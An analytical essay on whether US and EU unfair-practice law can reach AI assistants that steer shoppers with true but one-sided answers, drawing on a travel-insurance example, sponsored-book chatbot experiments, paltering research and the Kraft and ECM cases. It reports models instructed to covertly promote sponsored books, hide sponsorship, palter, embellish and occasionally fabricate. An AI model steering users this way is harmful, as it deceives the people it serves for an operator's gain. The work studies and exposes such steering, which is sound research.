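# Can unfair-practice law reach AI steering that contains no false statement?

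## What steering without a false statement is, and which laws might apply

An AI assistant steers a user when it shapes a conversation so that the user is more likely to choose what the operator prefers. The operator is the company that runs the assistant and sets its instructions, and it may earn a commission on some of the products the assistant discusses. Consumer law in the United States and the European Union has long dealt with sellers who lie and, with more difficulty, with sellers who mislead people without lying. A conversational assistant is well suited to misleading people without lying because it can choose which facts to present and emphasize for each user.

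Suppose a user asks an assistant to help choose between two travel insurance policies. Policy A costs €62 and pays the assistant's operator a commission. Policy B costs €48, pays no commission and gives the same cover. Claims on either policy can take 30 days. A fair answer would be that the cover is equal, A costs €14 more, and the operator earns money if the user picks A. Most people who read that would presumably buy B.

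The assistant gives one of two other answers. In version one, it warns that claims on B "can take 30 days" but doesn't mention that the same is true of A. In version two, it gives no warning, but describes A at length and B in one flat line. Every sentence in both versions is true, yet a user who buys A because of either one loses €14. The operator stores no transcript, so once the chat closes, nobody can look up what the assistant said.

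### The terms

Neither version contains a false statement, meaning a sentence whose words are untrue, such as "A pays claims faster than B". The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, uses a broader standard. Its policy statement on deception counts any "express or implied statement contrary to fact" as a misrepresentation (FTC, 1983). An implied claim is one that listeners infer from a message that does not state it. Version one plausibly contains such a claim, since a warning about only one of two options suggests that the other does not have the problem.

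That makes the 30-day warning a half-truth, a true statement that misleads because it leaves out a necessary qualification. The official summary of the U.S. Supreme Court's *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024), a securities case, says that half-truths "state the truth only so far as it goes, while omitting critical qualifying information". Advertising law covered half-truths long before that. In its decision on the tractor maker International Harvester, the FTC (1984) described an earlier case about Geritol, a vitamin and iron product advertised as able to reduce tiredness. It could do so for the minority whose tiredness came from a deficiency, but the advertisements left out that most tiredness has other causes.

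A pure omission is silence about a matter when nothing said has created a false impression of it. The operator's commission is the clearest example, because the assistant never mentions who pays it. The equal cover in version two is a less certain one. The FTC distinguishes pure omissions from silence that implies something. A publisher who sells an abridged book without a notice has said nothing false, yet buyers assume they are getting the whole text. Similarly, if users take a long description of A and a single line on B to mean that B covers less, the silence about equal cover is not a pure omission. Calling version two a pure omission assumes that users don't infer this, and a regulator could challenge that assumption. The labels apply to particular facts, not whole conversations, so version one is both a half-truth about claims and a pure omission about the commission.

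The broader term, selective framing, means presenting only true statements, chosen or weighted so that the overall impression favours one option. It covers both versions, whether or not the framing misled anyone.

Puffery is praise too vague to test. If the assistant called A "a lovely way to travel with peace of mind", that would be puffery, and the FTC generally leaves alone exaggerations that ordinary consumers do not take seriously. Similar language can count as a claim depending on context. The FTC refused to treat "electronic miracle" as puffery when a seller of television antennas used the phrase amid other gross exaggerations. Version two may well contain some puffery, but its lopsidedness is not puffery, because the specific facts it gives about A are testable and true.

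### Paltering before and after chatbots

Psychologists call deceiving people with true statements "paltering". In *Artful Paltering*, Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2017) distinguish it from lying outright and lying by omission, using the example of a used car that failed to start twice in the past year. If a buyer asks whether the car has ever had problems, "This car has never had problems" is a lie. Replying that the car drives smoothly and started without trouble last week at −5 degrees Fahrenheit is a palter. If the buyer only remarks that the car seems perfect and the seller says nothing, the seller lies by omission. By these definitions, the 30-day warning is a palter. Version two is harder to classify because the assistant is passive about B's cover, but its long description of A actively tries to shape what the user believes.

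Paltering can work about as well as lying. In one of the experiments, 80 students each played a landowner and negotiated face to face with a buyer who secretly worked for the researchers. The land was worth far more for commercial development than for housing, and the buyer planned commercial development. When the seller asked about the buyer's plans, the buyer told the truth, lied, or paltered with statements such as "We have only ever developed residential property before."

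| What the buyer did | Lowest price the seller would accept (average) | Sellers who believed the buyer planned commercial use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Told the truth | $53.6 million | 92% |
| Paltered | $46.5 million | 8% |
| Lied | $45.2 million | 3% |

The difference between the palter and the lie was not statistically significant. All three groups of sellers trusted the buyer about equally until the researchers revealed the buyer's real plans. Trust then fell sharply in both the group that had heard the lie and the group that had heard the palter.

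This is a problem for any system that relies on complaints, because someone who overpays €14 after a friendly chat has no reason to complain. The experiment was small and used coached human actors and a single decisive fact, so its numbers can't be assumed to hold for software. A large book-buying experiment has since measured what chatbots can do.

People also seem to find paltering easier to justify than lying. Rogers and colleagues offered 550 online participants a chance to mislead an imaginary car buyer for a bonus. When the misleading option was a palter, 71% took it, compared with 55% when it was an outright lie, even though the lie had better odds of earning the bonus. In a separate survey of 184 executives, 52% said they paltered in at least some of their negotiations, and 21% said they lied in at least some. The survey calls for caution because one of the paper's authors, Francesca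 Gino, later faced accusations of fabricating data in other papers. On Many Co-Authors' *Living #49*, a page where her co-authors record who handled which data, three of the four say she helped collect data for this survey but for none of the paper's other studies. The fourth does not know. The online experiment supports the same conclusion without the survey. Similarly, a product team that would never tell an assistant to lie might still approve an instruction to bring out the strengths of a partner's policy.

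Such an instruction may not be necessary. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested language models on 2,400 scenarios in which an assistant typically recommends products or gives expert guidance. One model wrote, "Historically, the fund has demonstrated strong returns," but left out the fund's high risks. They found that reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method that rewards answers people approve of, made paltering more frequent and more harmful. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the rates are weak evidence about current assistants.

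Their finding about human judges may last longer. When they asked people to label the models' answers for paltering and three other kinds of empty or evasive talk, the labelers hardly agreed. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from 0.03 to 0.18. Rogers and colleagues had got much better results from 100 lay participants, who on average correctly sorted 7.9 of nine invented cases into lies, palters and omissions. But those cases spelled out the hidden fact, and answers from a working assistant are evidently harder to sort.

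### The four laws

Section 5 of the US Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" by businesses in most sectors. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably on a material point, meaning one likely to affect their choice or conduct. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. The FTC enforces the Act, and consumers cannot sue under it. FTC staff attorney Atleson wrote in *The Luring Test* that people should know if an AI product's response steers them towards a seller because of a commercial relationship, but this was staff commentary and created no rule. Another federal statute withdraws the FTC Act from insurance business that the states regulate, a problem that would not arise if the same two answers were about suitcases.

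The European Union's *Unfair Commercial Practices Directive* (2005) binds traders, meaning anyone who acts for business purposes and anyone who acts in a trader's name or on its behalf. It covers acts, omissions and representations directly connected with promoting, selling or supplying a product to consumers, and it prohibits misleading and aggressive practices. Article 6 treats a presentation that deceives as misleading "even if the information is factually correct". Member states write these rules into national law and set the penalties. They must let people or organisations with a legitimate interest start proceedings before a court or an authority, and they may set stricter rules for financial services. Separate EU rules on selling insurance require many intermediaries to disclose commissions, but the example does not consider those rules.

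Article 25 of the EU's Digital Services Act bars providers of online platforms from designing, organising or operating their online interfaces in a way that deceives or manipulates users, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. Online platforms are, roughly, services that spread their users' content to the public, such as social networks and marketplaces. The rule is usually aimed at dark patterns, such as a hidden cancel button. The European Commission leads supervision of the largest platforms, and national authorities supervise the rest.

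The EU's AI Act bans certain manipulative uses of AI. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank on data protection, the ban applies to both the providers of AI systems and the organisations that use them (deployers). It covers subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. To be banned, a technique must materially distort a person's behaviour and cause significant harm, or be reasonably likely to. Amendments in June 2026 made compliance easier for companies but kept the Act's main provisions, according to the European Parliament's press release *AI Act* (2026). National authorities share enforcement with the Commission's AI Office. Rijo (2026), in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*, reported draft rules that would give the Office five years to fine operators of platforms and models. Six kinds of investigative step could each restart that period,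 up to a limit of ten years.

### Coverage and proof

Each of these laws raises two questions that are easy to confuse. The first is whether the rule, as written and interpreted, covers an answer that is true but one-sided. The answer may differ between the 30-day warning and the lopsided description, and it may also differ for an operator that counts as a trader but not as an online platform. The second question is whether someone can prove what the assistant told its users and, under some of the laws, what harm followed.

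Even if a court held that version one is deceptive, an authority would still have to show that the assistant gave real customers the warning about B without the matching fact about A. This is simple to show for a printed advertisement, because everyone sees the same text and a survey can test what readers take from it. But an assistant writes a new answer each time, and in the example nobody kept the answers. The European Union directive provides for courts and authorities to require traders to back up their factual claims with evidence. That power is useful when the facts are in doubt, but it would help little here because the assistant's facts are all correct.

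Harm is also hard to measure. A loss of €14 is too small for most people to pursue, but across 100,000 buyers it comes to €1.4 million. The true total is lower, because some buyers would have chosen A even after a fair answer, and no single conversation shows which ones. This matters less in an FTC deception case, which doesn't require proof of actual injury, than under the AI Act's ban, which requires harm that is significant and at least reasonably likely.

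Good evidence also does not help if the law does not cover the conduct. An authority with a complete archive of version-two chats could prove every word the assistant said and still lose under a rule that permits silence.

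## The book-buying experiment: how much a chatbot can steer, and by what means

The insurance example assumes that a one-sided answer changes what people buy. In *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection*, Werner, Soraperra, Calvano and colleagues (2024) provided early evidence that it can. Their chatbots significantly shifted consumers' preferences without people noticing. Experiments of that period offered a simple choice between two things or took place in a constrained laboratory setting. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) used a setting much closer to an online shop.

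### A shop with randomly sponsored books

The researchers recruited 2,012 people in the United States who read e-books at least one or two days a week. Each participant browsed a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles, averaging $7.40 in price, and picked one to receive free after the study. In the chat conditions, participants told an AI assistant what they wanted to read, and the assistant searched the catalogue and showed five matching books at a time. The software randomly assigned each participant an assistant running on Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek v3.2, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 or Qwen3 235b, all frontier models at the time.

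The software randomly chose one book in five to be "sponsored", although no publisher had paid. The sponsored books were therefore no better or worse on average than the others, and someone choosing without any influence would pick one about 20% of the time. Sales data from a real shop can't provide this baseline, because a shop may promote a product that would have sold well anyway.

About 400 people took part in each of five conditions:

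- Search placement had no chatbot. Participants typed queries into an ordinary search page that put two sponsored books at the top of every ten results, without marking them.
- In chat placement, the assistant showed the sponsored book first in a row of five, with the catalogue's own descriptions. Its instructions told it to ignore which book was sponsored.
- In active persuasion, the assistant wrote its own description of each book. Its instructions were to make the sponsored one much more attractive than the rest, to nudge the user strongly towards it, and never to mention the sponsorship or the persuasion.
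- Labelled persuasion used much the same instructions without the secrecy. The researchers warned participants that the chatbot would promote some products, and a "Sponsored" label appeared beside those books.
- In concealed persuasion, the assistant had to persuade subtly enough that users would not suspect anything, and to keep its descriptions similar in length.

After choosing a book, participants said whether they had noticed any bias. They then decided whether to keep the book or take $1 in cash. The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and let everyone decide again.

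| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Detection accuracy | Kept the book over $1 | Change after the reveal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Search placement | 22.4% | 2.9% | 33.1% | −1.2 points |
| Chat placement | 26.8% | 3.6% | 30.3% | −3.2 points |
| Active persuasion | 61.2% | 17.9% | 37.6% | −5.2 points |
| Labelled persuasion | 55.5% | 35.1% | 38.7% | −5.0 points |
| Concealed persuasion | 40.7% | 9.5% | 38.2% | −5.2 points |

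### How far choices moved

Moving from a search page to a chatbot made little difference to how often people chose a sponsored book. The gap between the two placement conditions was 4.4 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Instructing the chatbot to persuade had a much larger effect, raising the share choosing a sponsored book by 34.4 points over a chatbot that only listed that book first.

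Concealment reduced the assistant's influence by about 20 points, but the assistant still beat chat placement by 13.8 points. An operator worried about regulators or bad publicity would presumably want something like the concealed version, so 40.7% may be the more realistic figure for a business.

All five models could do this. Under active persuasion, the share ranged from 47.6% with GPT-5.2 to 67.9% with Claude Opus 4.5, and no difference between models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Salvi and colleagues infer that models of this generation generally share the ability. That seems right, but only about 80 people used each model in each condition, so the experiment is weak evidence that the models are equally good at it.

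### What people noticed, and whether labels help

To measure detection accuracy, the experiment first asked participants whether they had noticed any bias. Those who said yes then picked out the books they thought the assistant had favoured, and their score was the proportion of those books that were sponsored. Those who said no scored zero. Detection accuracy therefore reflects how many of the chosen books were sponsored as well as how many people noticed bias.

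The 17.9% score for active persuasion is low because only 22.3% of participants reported any bias. Those who did scored 80.1% on average (0.223 × 0.801 ≈ 0.179), so people who noticed the steering usually knew which book it favoured. Under concealed persuasion, 14.6% reported bias, which is statistically indistinguishable from the 11.7% and 10.7% in the two placement conditions, which used an assistant or a search page without any persuasion.

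Accuracy reached only 35.1% even when a label stood next to the sponsored book. The researchers suspect that people saw the label without connecting it to the assistant's advice. The wording of the question may also have mattered. People who had been openly told about promoted products might not call the promotion "bias", so the score may understate how many recognized the promotion.

The labels and the warning reduced sponsored choices by 5.7 points, which was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval runs from a reduction of 15.2 points to an increase of 3.8, so the labels may still have had some effect, but the interval excludes the reduction of about 17 points needed to halve the effect of persuasion. The researchers also ran active persuasion in January 2026 and labelled persuasion in February, with separately recruited groups. A difference between the groups could therefore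 have hidden or imitated a small effect.

A more informative notice may work better. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 UK adults talk with a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. Without any notice, support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale. With a prominent label telling people they were dealing with AI, it rose by 13.1 points. The EU's AI Act has required this kind of information since August 2026. A third group saw the same label plus the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for, its method and the order to hide its goal. Their support rose by only 6.3 points.

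The AI label probably failed because it gave participants no new information. Between 98% and 99% of participants in every group, including the one without a label, knew that they had talked to a chatbot. The instructions did give them new information.

However, a bare statement of intent may not be enough. In *Just the Facts* (2026), an AI argued people out of conspiracy beliefs, and telling participants beforehand that it would try to persuade them did not detectably weaken the effect. The two results are compatible if Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's notice worked mainly because it detailed the chatbot's instructions or revealed that the chatbot had orders to conceal its goal. They tested those elements only together, so their experiment can't show whether either one explains the difference. They also caution that notices may become less effective as people get used to them, and that a notice's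 accuracy depends on the honesty of the company that writes it. Neither experiment involved shopping, where people may care less about being persuaded than they do in politics.

### Eleven ways to favour a book

To find out how the assistants persuaded, two of the researchers read samples of the conversations and listed eleven strategies. Three AI models then checked every book description in the 1,207 persuasion conversations for these strategies, and a strategy counted as present only if all three agreed. Salvi and colleagues divided the strategies into promotion and disparagement. Their definitions also make it possible to sort the strategies roughly by truthfulness, which matters more for the law.

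| Strategy | What the assistant does | False, puffery, or true but selective? | Link with a sponsored choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Positive amplification | Uses superlatives or emotional language that the catalogue does not justify | Mostly puffery | None found |
| Social proof | Uses ratings or popularity as a selling point | True but selective | None found |
| Personalization | Connects the book to tastes the user has mentioned | True but selective, with some puffery | +11.8 points |
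| Embellishment | States as fact praise that the catalogue can't confirm | Unsupported, possibly false | None found |
| Hard fabrication | Makes a positive claim that the catalogue disproves | False | None found |
| Sponsorship legitimization | Presents the sponsorship as a sign of quality | False here | None found |
| Active hedging | Adds caveats or warnings | True but selective, if the caveat is accurate | +20.9 points |
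| Understated description | Gives a flat, minimal description | True but selective | +18.9 points |
| Negative contrast | Compares the book unfavourably with another one shown | True but selective, if the comparison is fair | None found |
| Negative embellishment | States as fact criticism that the catalogue can't confirm | Unsupported, possibly false | None found |
| Negative fabrication | Makes a negative claim that the catalogue disproves | False | None found |

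Some of these are hard to classify. "Critics consider this a must-read" makes a checkable claim about what critics think, so it is not puffery. But it is not a known falsehood either, so embellishment needs its own category. Sponsorship legitimization was always false here because the software had chosen the books at random, but it would be true in a shop that selected sponsored products for quality.

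Under active persuasion, positive amplification appeared in descriptions of sponsored books 96 percentage points more often than in descriptions of the others. The gap was 65 points for personalization, 43 for embellishment and 33 for social proof. Disparagement was more common for the unsponsored books, whose descriptions were 55 points more likely to include caveats and 42 points more likely to be flat. Descriptions of sponsored books were also 67 words longer on average.

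The gap for hard fabrication was only 3 points, but that figure may understate how much the assistants steered with false statements. The coders counted a statement as a fabrication only when the rating, review count, genre or description in the catalogue disproved it, so an invented prize that the catalogue did not rule out would not necessarily count. The rule that all three models had to agree also removed doubtful cases. Embellishment, which includes claims that may well have been invented, was far more common.

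Still, the strategies most strongly linked to a sponsored choice need no false statement. For each conversation, the researchers calculated how much more often each of eleven strategies appeared for the sponsored books than for the others, reversing the sign for disparagement. They then estimated how these gaps related to the user's choice, accounting for the condition and the model. Active hedging had the strongest link. Compared with equal treatment, putting caveats on every rival and none on the sponsored book went with a 20.9-point higher chance of a sponsored choice. Understated description came next, at 18.9 points, followed by personalization. In the two insurance answers, the 30-day warning about policy B is active hedging, and the single flat line about B is understated description.

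These associations do not prove that the strategies affected users' choices, because the assistant chose its strategies during the conversation instead of having the researchers assign them. For example, if a user asks for a novel about first contact with aliens and the only good match is the sponsored book, the assistant can honestly explain why it fits and warn that the other four do not. The user might then pick the sponsored book, but might have done so without the commentary. The conversation would still contain plenty of hedging and end in a sponsored choice.

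The assistants praised almost every sponsored book, so there were hardly any conversations without praise to compare with. Praise may have worked very well without the effect showing up in this analysis.

The concealed condition gives some further evidence that the strategies affected people's choices. The researchers controlled whether the chatbot was told to be subtle, and that instruction narrowed the hedging gap from 55 to 38 points and the flat-description gap from 42 to 8. Sponsored choices fell by 20.5 points, and changes in the eleven strategies accounted for about 57% of that fall. But the instruction changed many things about the conversations, including the length of the descriptions, so it's unclear which change mattered.

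If disparagement does matter, it may help explain why the labels had so little effect. A "Sponsored" label appears beside the book the operator wants to sell, so it gives the shopper no reason to distrust the lukewarm descriptions of the other four.

The coding is encouraging for anyone who would need to prove steering from transcripts. The two researchers agreed well on a test sample, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.87 out of 1 and a lowest score of 0.67, for understated description. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people judging persuasive conversations agreed much less about true but misleading statements, which had the lowest kappa of any category, at 0.36. A likely reason is that the book coders only had to spot features of the wording, such as a caveat, and did not have to decide whether it would mislead anyone. They had also written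 the definitions themselves, so outsiders would probably agree less.

The list covers only what assistants wrote about books, but an assistant can also steer through the questions it asks. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) describes a shopping assistant that tends to ask about a feature on which the promoted product does well. The user answers truthfully but never gets to mention the feature that matters more to them, so an honest recommendation based on those answers can pick the wrong product. In simulations without human participants, explicit directions about what to ask had an effect, but a mild commercial instruction did not. An assistant steering this way might say nothing about any product until the final recommendation.

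### Did the steering leave anyone worse off?

The results on keeping the book weaken any claim of harm, because people whom the assistants had talked into unwanted books should have been more likely to take the dollar instead. The share who kept the book ranged from 30.3% to 38.7% across conditions, and the differences were not statistically significant. The rates were slightly higher in the three persuasion conditions than in the two placement conditions. Participants' confidence that the book suited them did not differ significantly either.

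This gives an operator a reasonable argument that its customers were content, but the argument is weaker than it first appears because the experiment left little room for loss. The books were free, so nobody could overpay as the buyer of policy A does. The sponsored book was also picked at random from five reasonable matches, whereas a real operator promotes whatever it is paid to promote, which may be more expensive or worse. But Salvi and colleagues note that a real advertiser could also match products to each user's tastes, which might make persuasion stronger and perhaps leave the user happier.

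The dollar is also a limited measure because it shows only how much people valued the book they chose. The researchers take the stable keep rates as a sign of genuine conviction, but a warm, one-sided description could create that conviction, and people would then keep a book even if they would have enjoyed another one more. The measure is also not very precise. The confidence interval for the difference in keep rate between active persuasion and search placement runs from a loss of almost 5 points to a gain of almost 14.

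Most people who had kept their book still kept it after learning about the sponsorship, but some changed their minds. In the active persuasion group of 404, 26 people gave up their book for the cash and 5 switched the other way, so the keep rate fell by about 5 points. The drop was almost the same in the other two persuasion conditions, including the one with labels, so people evidently learned something from the full explanation that they hadn't learned from the labels. But the keep rate also fell by 3.2 points in chat placement, where the assistant had not tried to persuade anyone. At least part of the reaction may therefore have been to the sponsorship, and the persuasion itself may account for only a couple of points.

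A court should hesitate to apply these figures to other products. The experiment covered only books, which are cheap, and a single session, and the whole study took a median of about 11 minutes. Somebody buying insurance might read more carefully, or might rely on the assistant more because the subject is harder. Repeated use could also build trust in the assistant or suspicion of it.

### Steering with true statements only

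The experiment had no condition that limited the assistant to true statements, and this is its most important gap for the legal question. The 61.2% is the result of everything the assistants did, including embellishment and occasional fabrication, so the experiment doesn't show how much of that figure would remain without those.

The best test of a truth rule concerns conspiracy theories. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had GPT-4o argue for or against it. When the model argued in favour under its standard settings, belief rose by 11.9 points on a 100-point scale. In a separate study with 818 participants, the researchers told the model to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Belief then rose by 4.6 points, roughly two-thirds less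 than in the earlier studies but still a statistically significant increase.

Some of the fall came from the model not following instructions. In 14.8% of the conversations where it was told to promote the theory, it failed to argue for it, and often argued against it once it began listing facts. When it did argue for the theory, it had 64% of the standard model's effect. Under the truth rule, an automated fact-check still rated 5.9% of claims as false, down from 22.8%. But even in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, belief rose by about 5 points. Costello and colleagues attribute this to paltering, in which the model picked out suggestive facts, left out context, and placed true claims side by side so that they implied something false.

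A truth rule would probably hamper a shopping assistant less than it hampered the model arguing for conspiracy theories. About 91% of those theories were false, so the model had to argue against the evidence. When it argued against the theories under the same rule, it was about as persuasive as before. The rule's effect therefore seems to depend on which side the facts favour. When five novels all suit the user, the facts hardly favour one over another. In the insurance example, they are mildly against policy A, the more expensive one, but the assistant can still say plenty of true things in its favour. This is an inference from a very different subject and would need a shopping experiment to confirm it.

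Research on political persuasion also suggests that chatbots don't need to lie to persuade people. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), telling a model to use fabricated information raised the share of inaccurate claims by 2.5 points but did not make it significantly more persuasive. The number of claims seems to matter more. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), the number of checkable claims in a conversation strongly predicted how far it moved people. Limiting the AI's output cut its claims from about 37 to 12 per conversation and reduced its persuasiveness to human levels. Book recommendations may work differently. The assistants described sponsored books in less analytical language than the rest, which does not suggest that they persuaded people with evidence.

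The thesis *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) describes a commercial example, a system called AI Realtor that writes property descriptions from verified facts and adapts them to the buyer's preferences. Human evaluators rated its descriptions as more persuasive than those of professional estate agents, and checks found its descriptions at least about as accurate. The evaluators were rating text, not buying property.

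Models may also slant true information without being told to persuade anyone. *JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026) tested 12 models on 160 scenarios, each with three facts in favour of a decision and three against. Each model wrote a neutral summary, then a second one for an institution with a goal, such as getting more people to sign up for a financial product. The instructions gave the goal but did not say how to achieve it.

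The models included 99.6% of the unfavourable facts in the neutral summaries and 98.5% in the others. The main changes were in order and wording. Favourable facts came before unfavourable ones in about 11 more of every 100 pairs, and the wording shifted towards the institution's goal in all 12 models. For example, a maximum cost of $8,900 might become "just $8,900". A small AI model judged the wording, though its judgments agreed substantially with human ones in a check.

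Giannouris and colleagues measured the summaries but not their effect on people's decisions. There is some evidence that slanted summaries affect readers. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), 2,004 people viewed mock search pages, and those who saw an AI summary moved towards its position on the issue, compared with those who saw none. That comparison doesn't show how much of the shift came from wording and order and how much from reading a summary at all. But if wording and order are enough to steer buyers, a rule against leaving out important facts would not cover most of what the models in the book-buying experiment did.

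## Kraft and International Harvester: half-truths and silence under US law

Under US law, an answer made up entirely of true facts can still be deceptive, because the test is what a reasonable listener takes it to mean. If silence creates no false belief, the FTC has to use its power over unfair practices, which requires more proof. Kraft, a case about cheese slices, and International Harvester, a case about tractors, show the boundary between deception and unfairness. This section uses the insurance answers as an example that applies to any product the FTC can police.

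### The 1983 deception test

Under its 1983 policy statement, the FTC must show a material representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably in the circumstances. Two commissioners voted against the statement, but appeals courts have since relied on it.

The FTC does not need to find anyone who believed something false. *Comments of Free Press* (Jindia, Benavidez and Wood, 2026) cites a 2006 appeals court decision for that rule. The FTC does not need to prove intent either, as it noted in *In the Matter of International Harvester Company* (1984). An operator therefore can't defend itself by showing that it never told its assistant to mislead anyone, or that the behavior came from training.

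The word "reasonably" rules out fanciful readings. A few people may think all Danish pastry comes from Denmark, but a bakery in Ohio can still sell it under that name. But a reading can be reasonable even if most people don't share it. Misleading a significant minority of reasonable consumers is enough, and a seller whose words have two reasonable meanings is liable if one of them is false.

The FTC also looks at the whole message, including the order of its statements. Listerine's label put "Kills Germs By Millions On Contact" directly before a mention of colds and sore throats. The agency read the two together as a claim that the mouthwash could prevent or cure colds.

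Materiality is often easy to show. The FTC presumes it for express claims, for implied claims that the seller meant to make, and for claims about central matters such as safety, cost or whether the product works. For other claims, the FTC may need evidence, such as a survey. It takes people's preferences as they are, so a traveller who hates waiting for an insurance payout does not have to justify the dislike.

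The FTC also does not ask whether the product people chose was worse than the alternatives, because deception law protects the choice itself. The stable keep rates in the book-buying experiment would therefore be a poor defence to a deception charge.

### Five ounces of milk

In the early 1980s, Kraft was losing customers to cheaper imitation cheese slices, which their makers advertised as equally nutritious. It responded with advertisements saying that each slice of Kraft Singles was made with five ounces of milk. The figure was correct, but about 30% of the calcium in that milk was lost in processing. The dispute over the advertisements led to the Seventh Circuit's *Kraft, Inc., Petitioner, v. Federal Trade Commission, Respondent* (1992), the leading appeals decision on when the FTC may find that an advertisement implies a claim it does not state.

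The FTC accused Kraft of falsely implying that a slice contained as much calcium as five ounces of milk and more calcium than most imitation slices. Kraft's slices and most imitation slices actually contained roughly the same amount.

One set of advertisements showed a mother who had thought of "skimping" on her daughter. She explained that imitation slices use hardly any milk, but Kraft has five ounces, "So her little bones get calcium they need to grow." Milk poured into a glass up to a five-ounce mark. The FTC found both false claims in these advertisements, relying on details such as the word "so", which tied the milk to the calcium, and the words "hardly any" and "but", which contrasted Kraft with its rivals.

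The other set of ads showed children posing for a class photograph. The ads described Kraft Singles as made from five ounces of milk per slice and "concentrated with calcium", and didn't mention imitation slices. The FTC found that these ads also conveyed the claim about milk, but not the claim about imitations, because nothing in them prompted a comparison.

The court rejected Kraft's argument that the class-picture advertisements couldn't deceive anyone because every statement in them was true. Most shoppers don't know that processing removes calcium, so the true statement about milk left them with a false belief about the cheese. Kraft had added a small notice that a slice had 70% of the calcium in five ounces of milk, but the administrative judge who first heard the case found the notice too inconspicuous to correct that belief.

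The parties also disputed materiality. Kraft had a survey in which only 1.7% of respondents said they would stop buying Singles if they learned about the lost calcium. The FTC pointed to other Kraft surveys, in which 71% called calcium extremely or very important to their decision to buy. It also noted that Kraft kept the advertisements running after its own advertising agency, a television network, a consumer group and two government bodies had raised concerns, and that an executive credited the wording with reviving sales. The court thought it reasonable to infer that Kraft believed the claim sold cheese. An operator's sales tests could likewise support a finding of materiality if they showed that a certain instruction to the assistant sold more of policy A.

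### When the FTC needs outside evidence

Kraft mainly argued that the FTC should never find an implied claim without extrinsic evidence, which is evidence from outside the advertisement of how people understood it. It said the commissioners are mostly lawyers who read an advertisement already knowing which claims it is accused of making. The court rejected this rule. It said implied claims range from the obvious to the barely discernible, and the FTC may rely on its own reading if a claim is "reasonably clear from the face of the advertisement". Otherwise the FTC needs extrinsic evidence, such as surveys, consumer testimony or expert opinion.

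The court still found Kraft's argument persuasive as policy and suggested that outside evidence should perhaps be the norm. It upheld the FTC partly because appeals courts defer to the agency's findings of fact. Courts usually require outside evidence of implied claims in private suits under the Lanham Act, a federal law that companies use against rivals' false advertising. The insurer that sells policy B might therefore need a survey to win a case that the FTC could win without one.

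The Sixth Circuit's *ECM BioFilms, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (2017) illustrates what a survey can prove. ECM sold an additive that it said would make plastic break down faster, and its customers put the word "biodegradable" on millions of products. The FTC argued that the word alone implied that the plastic would break down completely in a landfill within five years. ECM agreed that this claim would be false but denied making it.

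The FTC's expert, Shane Frederick, collected nearly 29,000 responses online. He asked some people about a plastic item with the label and others about the same item without it.

| Item | Thought it would fully decompose within five years, no label | Same belief, with a "biodegradable" label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bottle | 13% | 44–49% |
| Food container | 16% | 44% |
| Bag | 21% | 41% |

The unlabelled items show how many people would have held the false belief anyway, so the label accounts only for the difference, which was 20 to 36 percentage points. ECM's own expert surveyed 400 people by telephone. Of those who gave a usable answer, 64% thought something biodegradable would decompose within five years. They made up 23% of the whole sample. The court considered that survey sufficient even without the FTC's.

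There is no fixed minimum share of buyers who must be misled, but the same court had earlier been unwilling to overturn a finding of deception when an advertisement misled 10% or 15% of them. ECM also objected that its customers' belief was unscientific, because nothing biodegrades within five years. The court replied that the test is the public's impression, whether or not it is scientifically sound.

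### A message that changes with every user

The "face" of the message is harder to identify when an assistant's answers differ from user to user than it was in Kraft's commercials. Kraft's two sets of advertisements belonged to one campaign and used similar language, yet only one set implied that Kraft was better than the imitations. So a regulator that found a false implication in one conversation could not assume that the next conversation contained it too.

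The closest precedent is probably the FTC's long-standing application of the deception test to spoken sales pitches, which, like AI conversations, vary from customer to customer. The FTC's policy statement mentions consumer testimony as especially useful in those cases. In a case against a car dealer, buyers had signed contracts stating that credit life insurance was optional, but their testimony showed that some salespeople had talked them into ignoring that statement. The law therefore doesn't require identical wording, but it does require witnesses who remember what they heard. Someone who chatted with an AI about travel insurance may not remember which policy came with a warning.

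A regulator could instead focus on the operator's instructions to the assistant, which may be the same for every user. The deception test covers practices as well as representations, and an instruction to mention slow claims only when discussing B would look like a practice. It would also be evidence of intent. The FTC doesn't have to prove intent, but doing so makes a case easier because the agency presumes that a reading the seller intended is reasonable and that an intended claim is material. Kraft's internal documents helped the FTC in this way.

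But users never see the instructions, so the agency would still have to connect those instructions to what the assistant wrote, perhaps by running the assistant many times. A lawyer for the operator would probably object that this substitutes averages for evidence. In *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission’s Proposed Policy Statement*, Sayyed (2026) argues that when implied claims are not evident on their face, the FTC must produce evidence for each company and each representation. Taken literally, that requirement would make a case against an assistant with millions of different conversations almost impossible. The sales-pitch cases suggest that courts can read it less strictly, but neither Kraft nor ECM settles the question.

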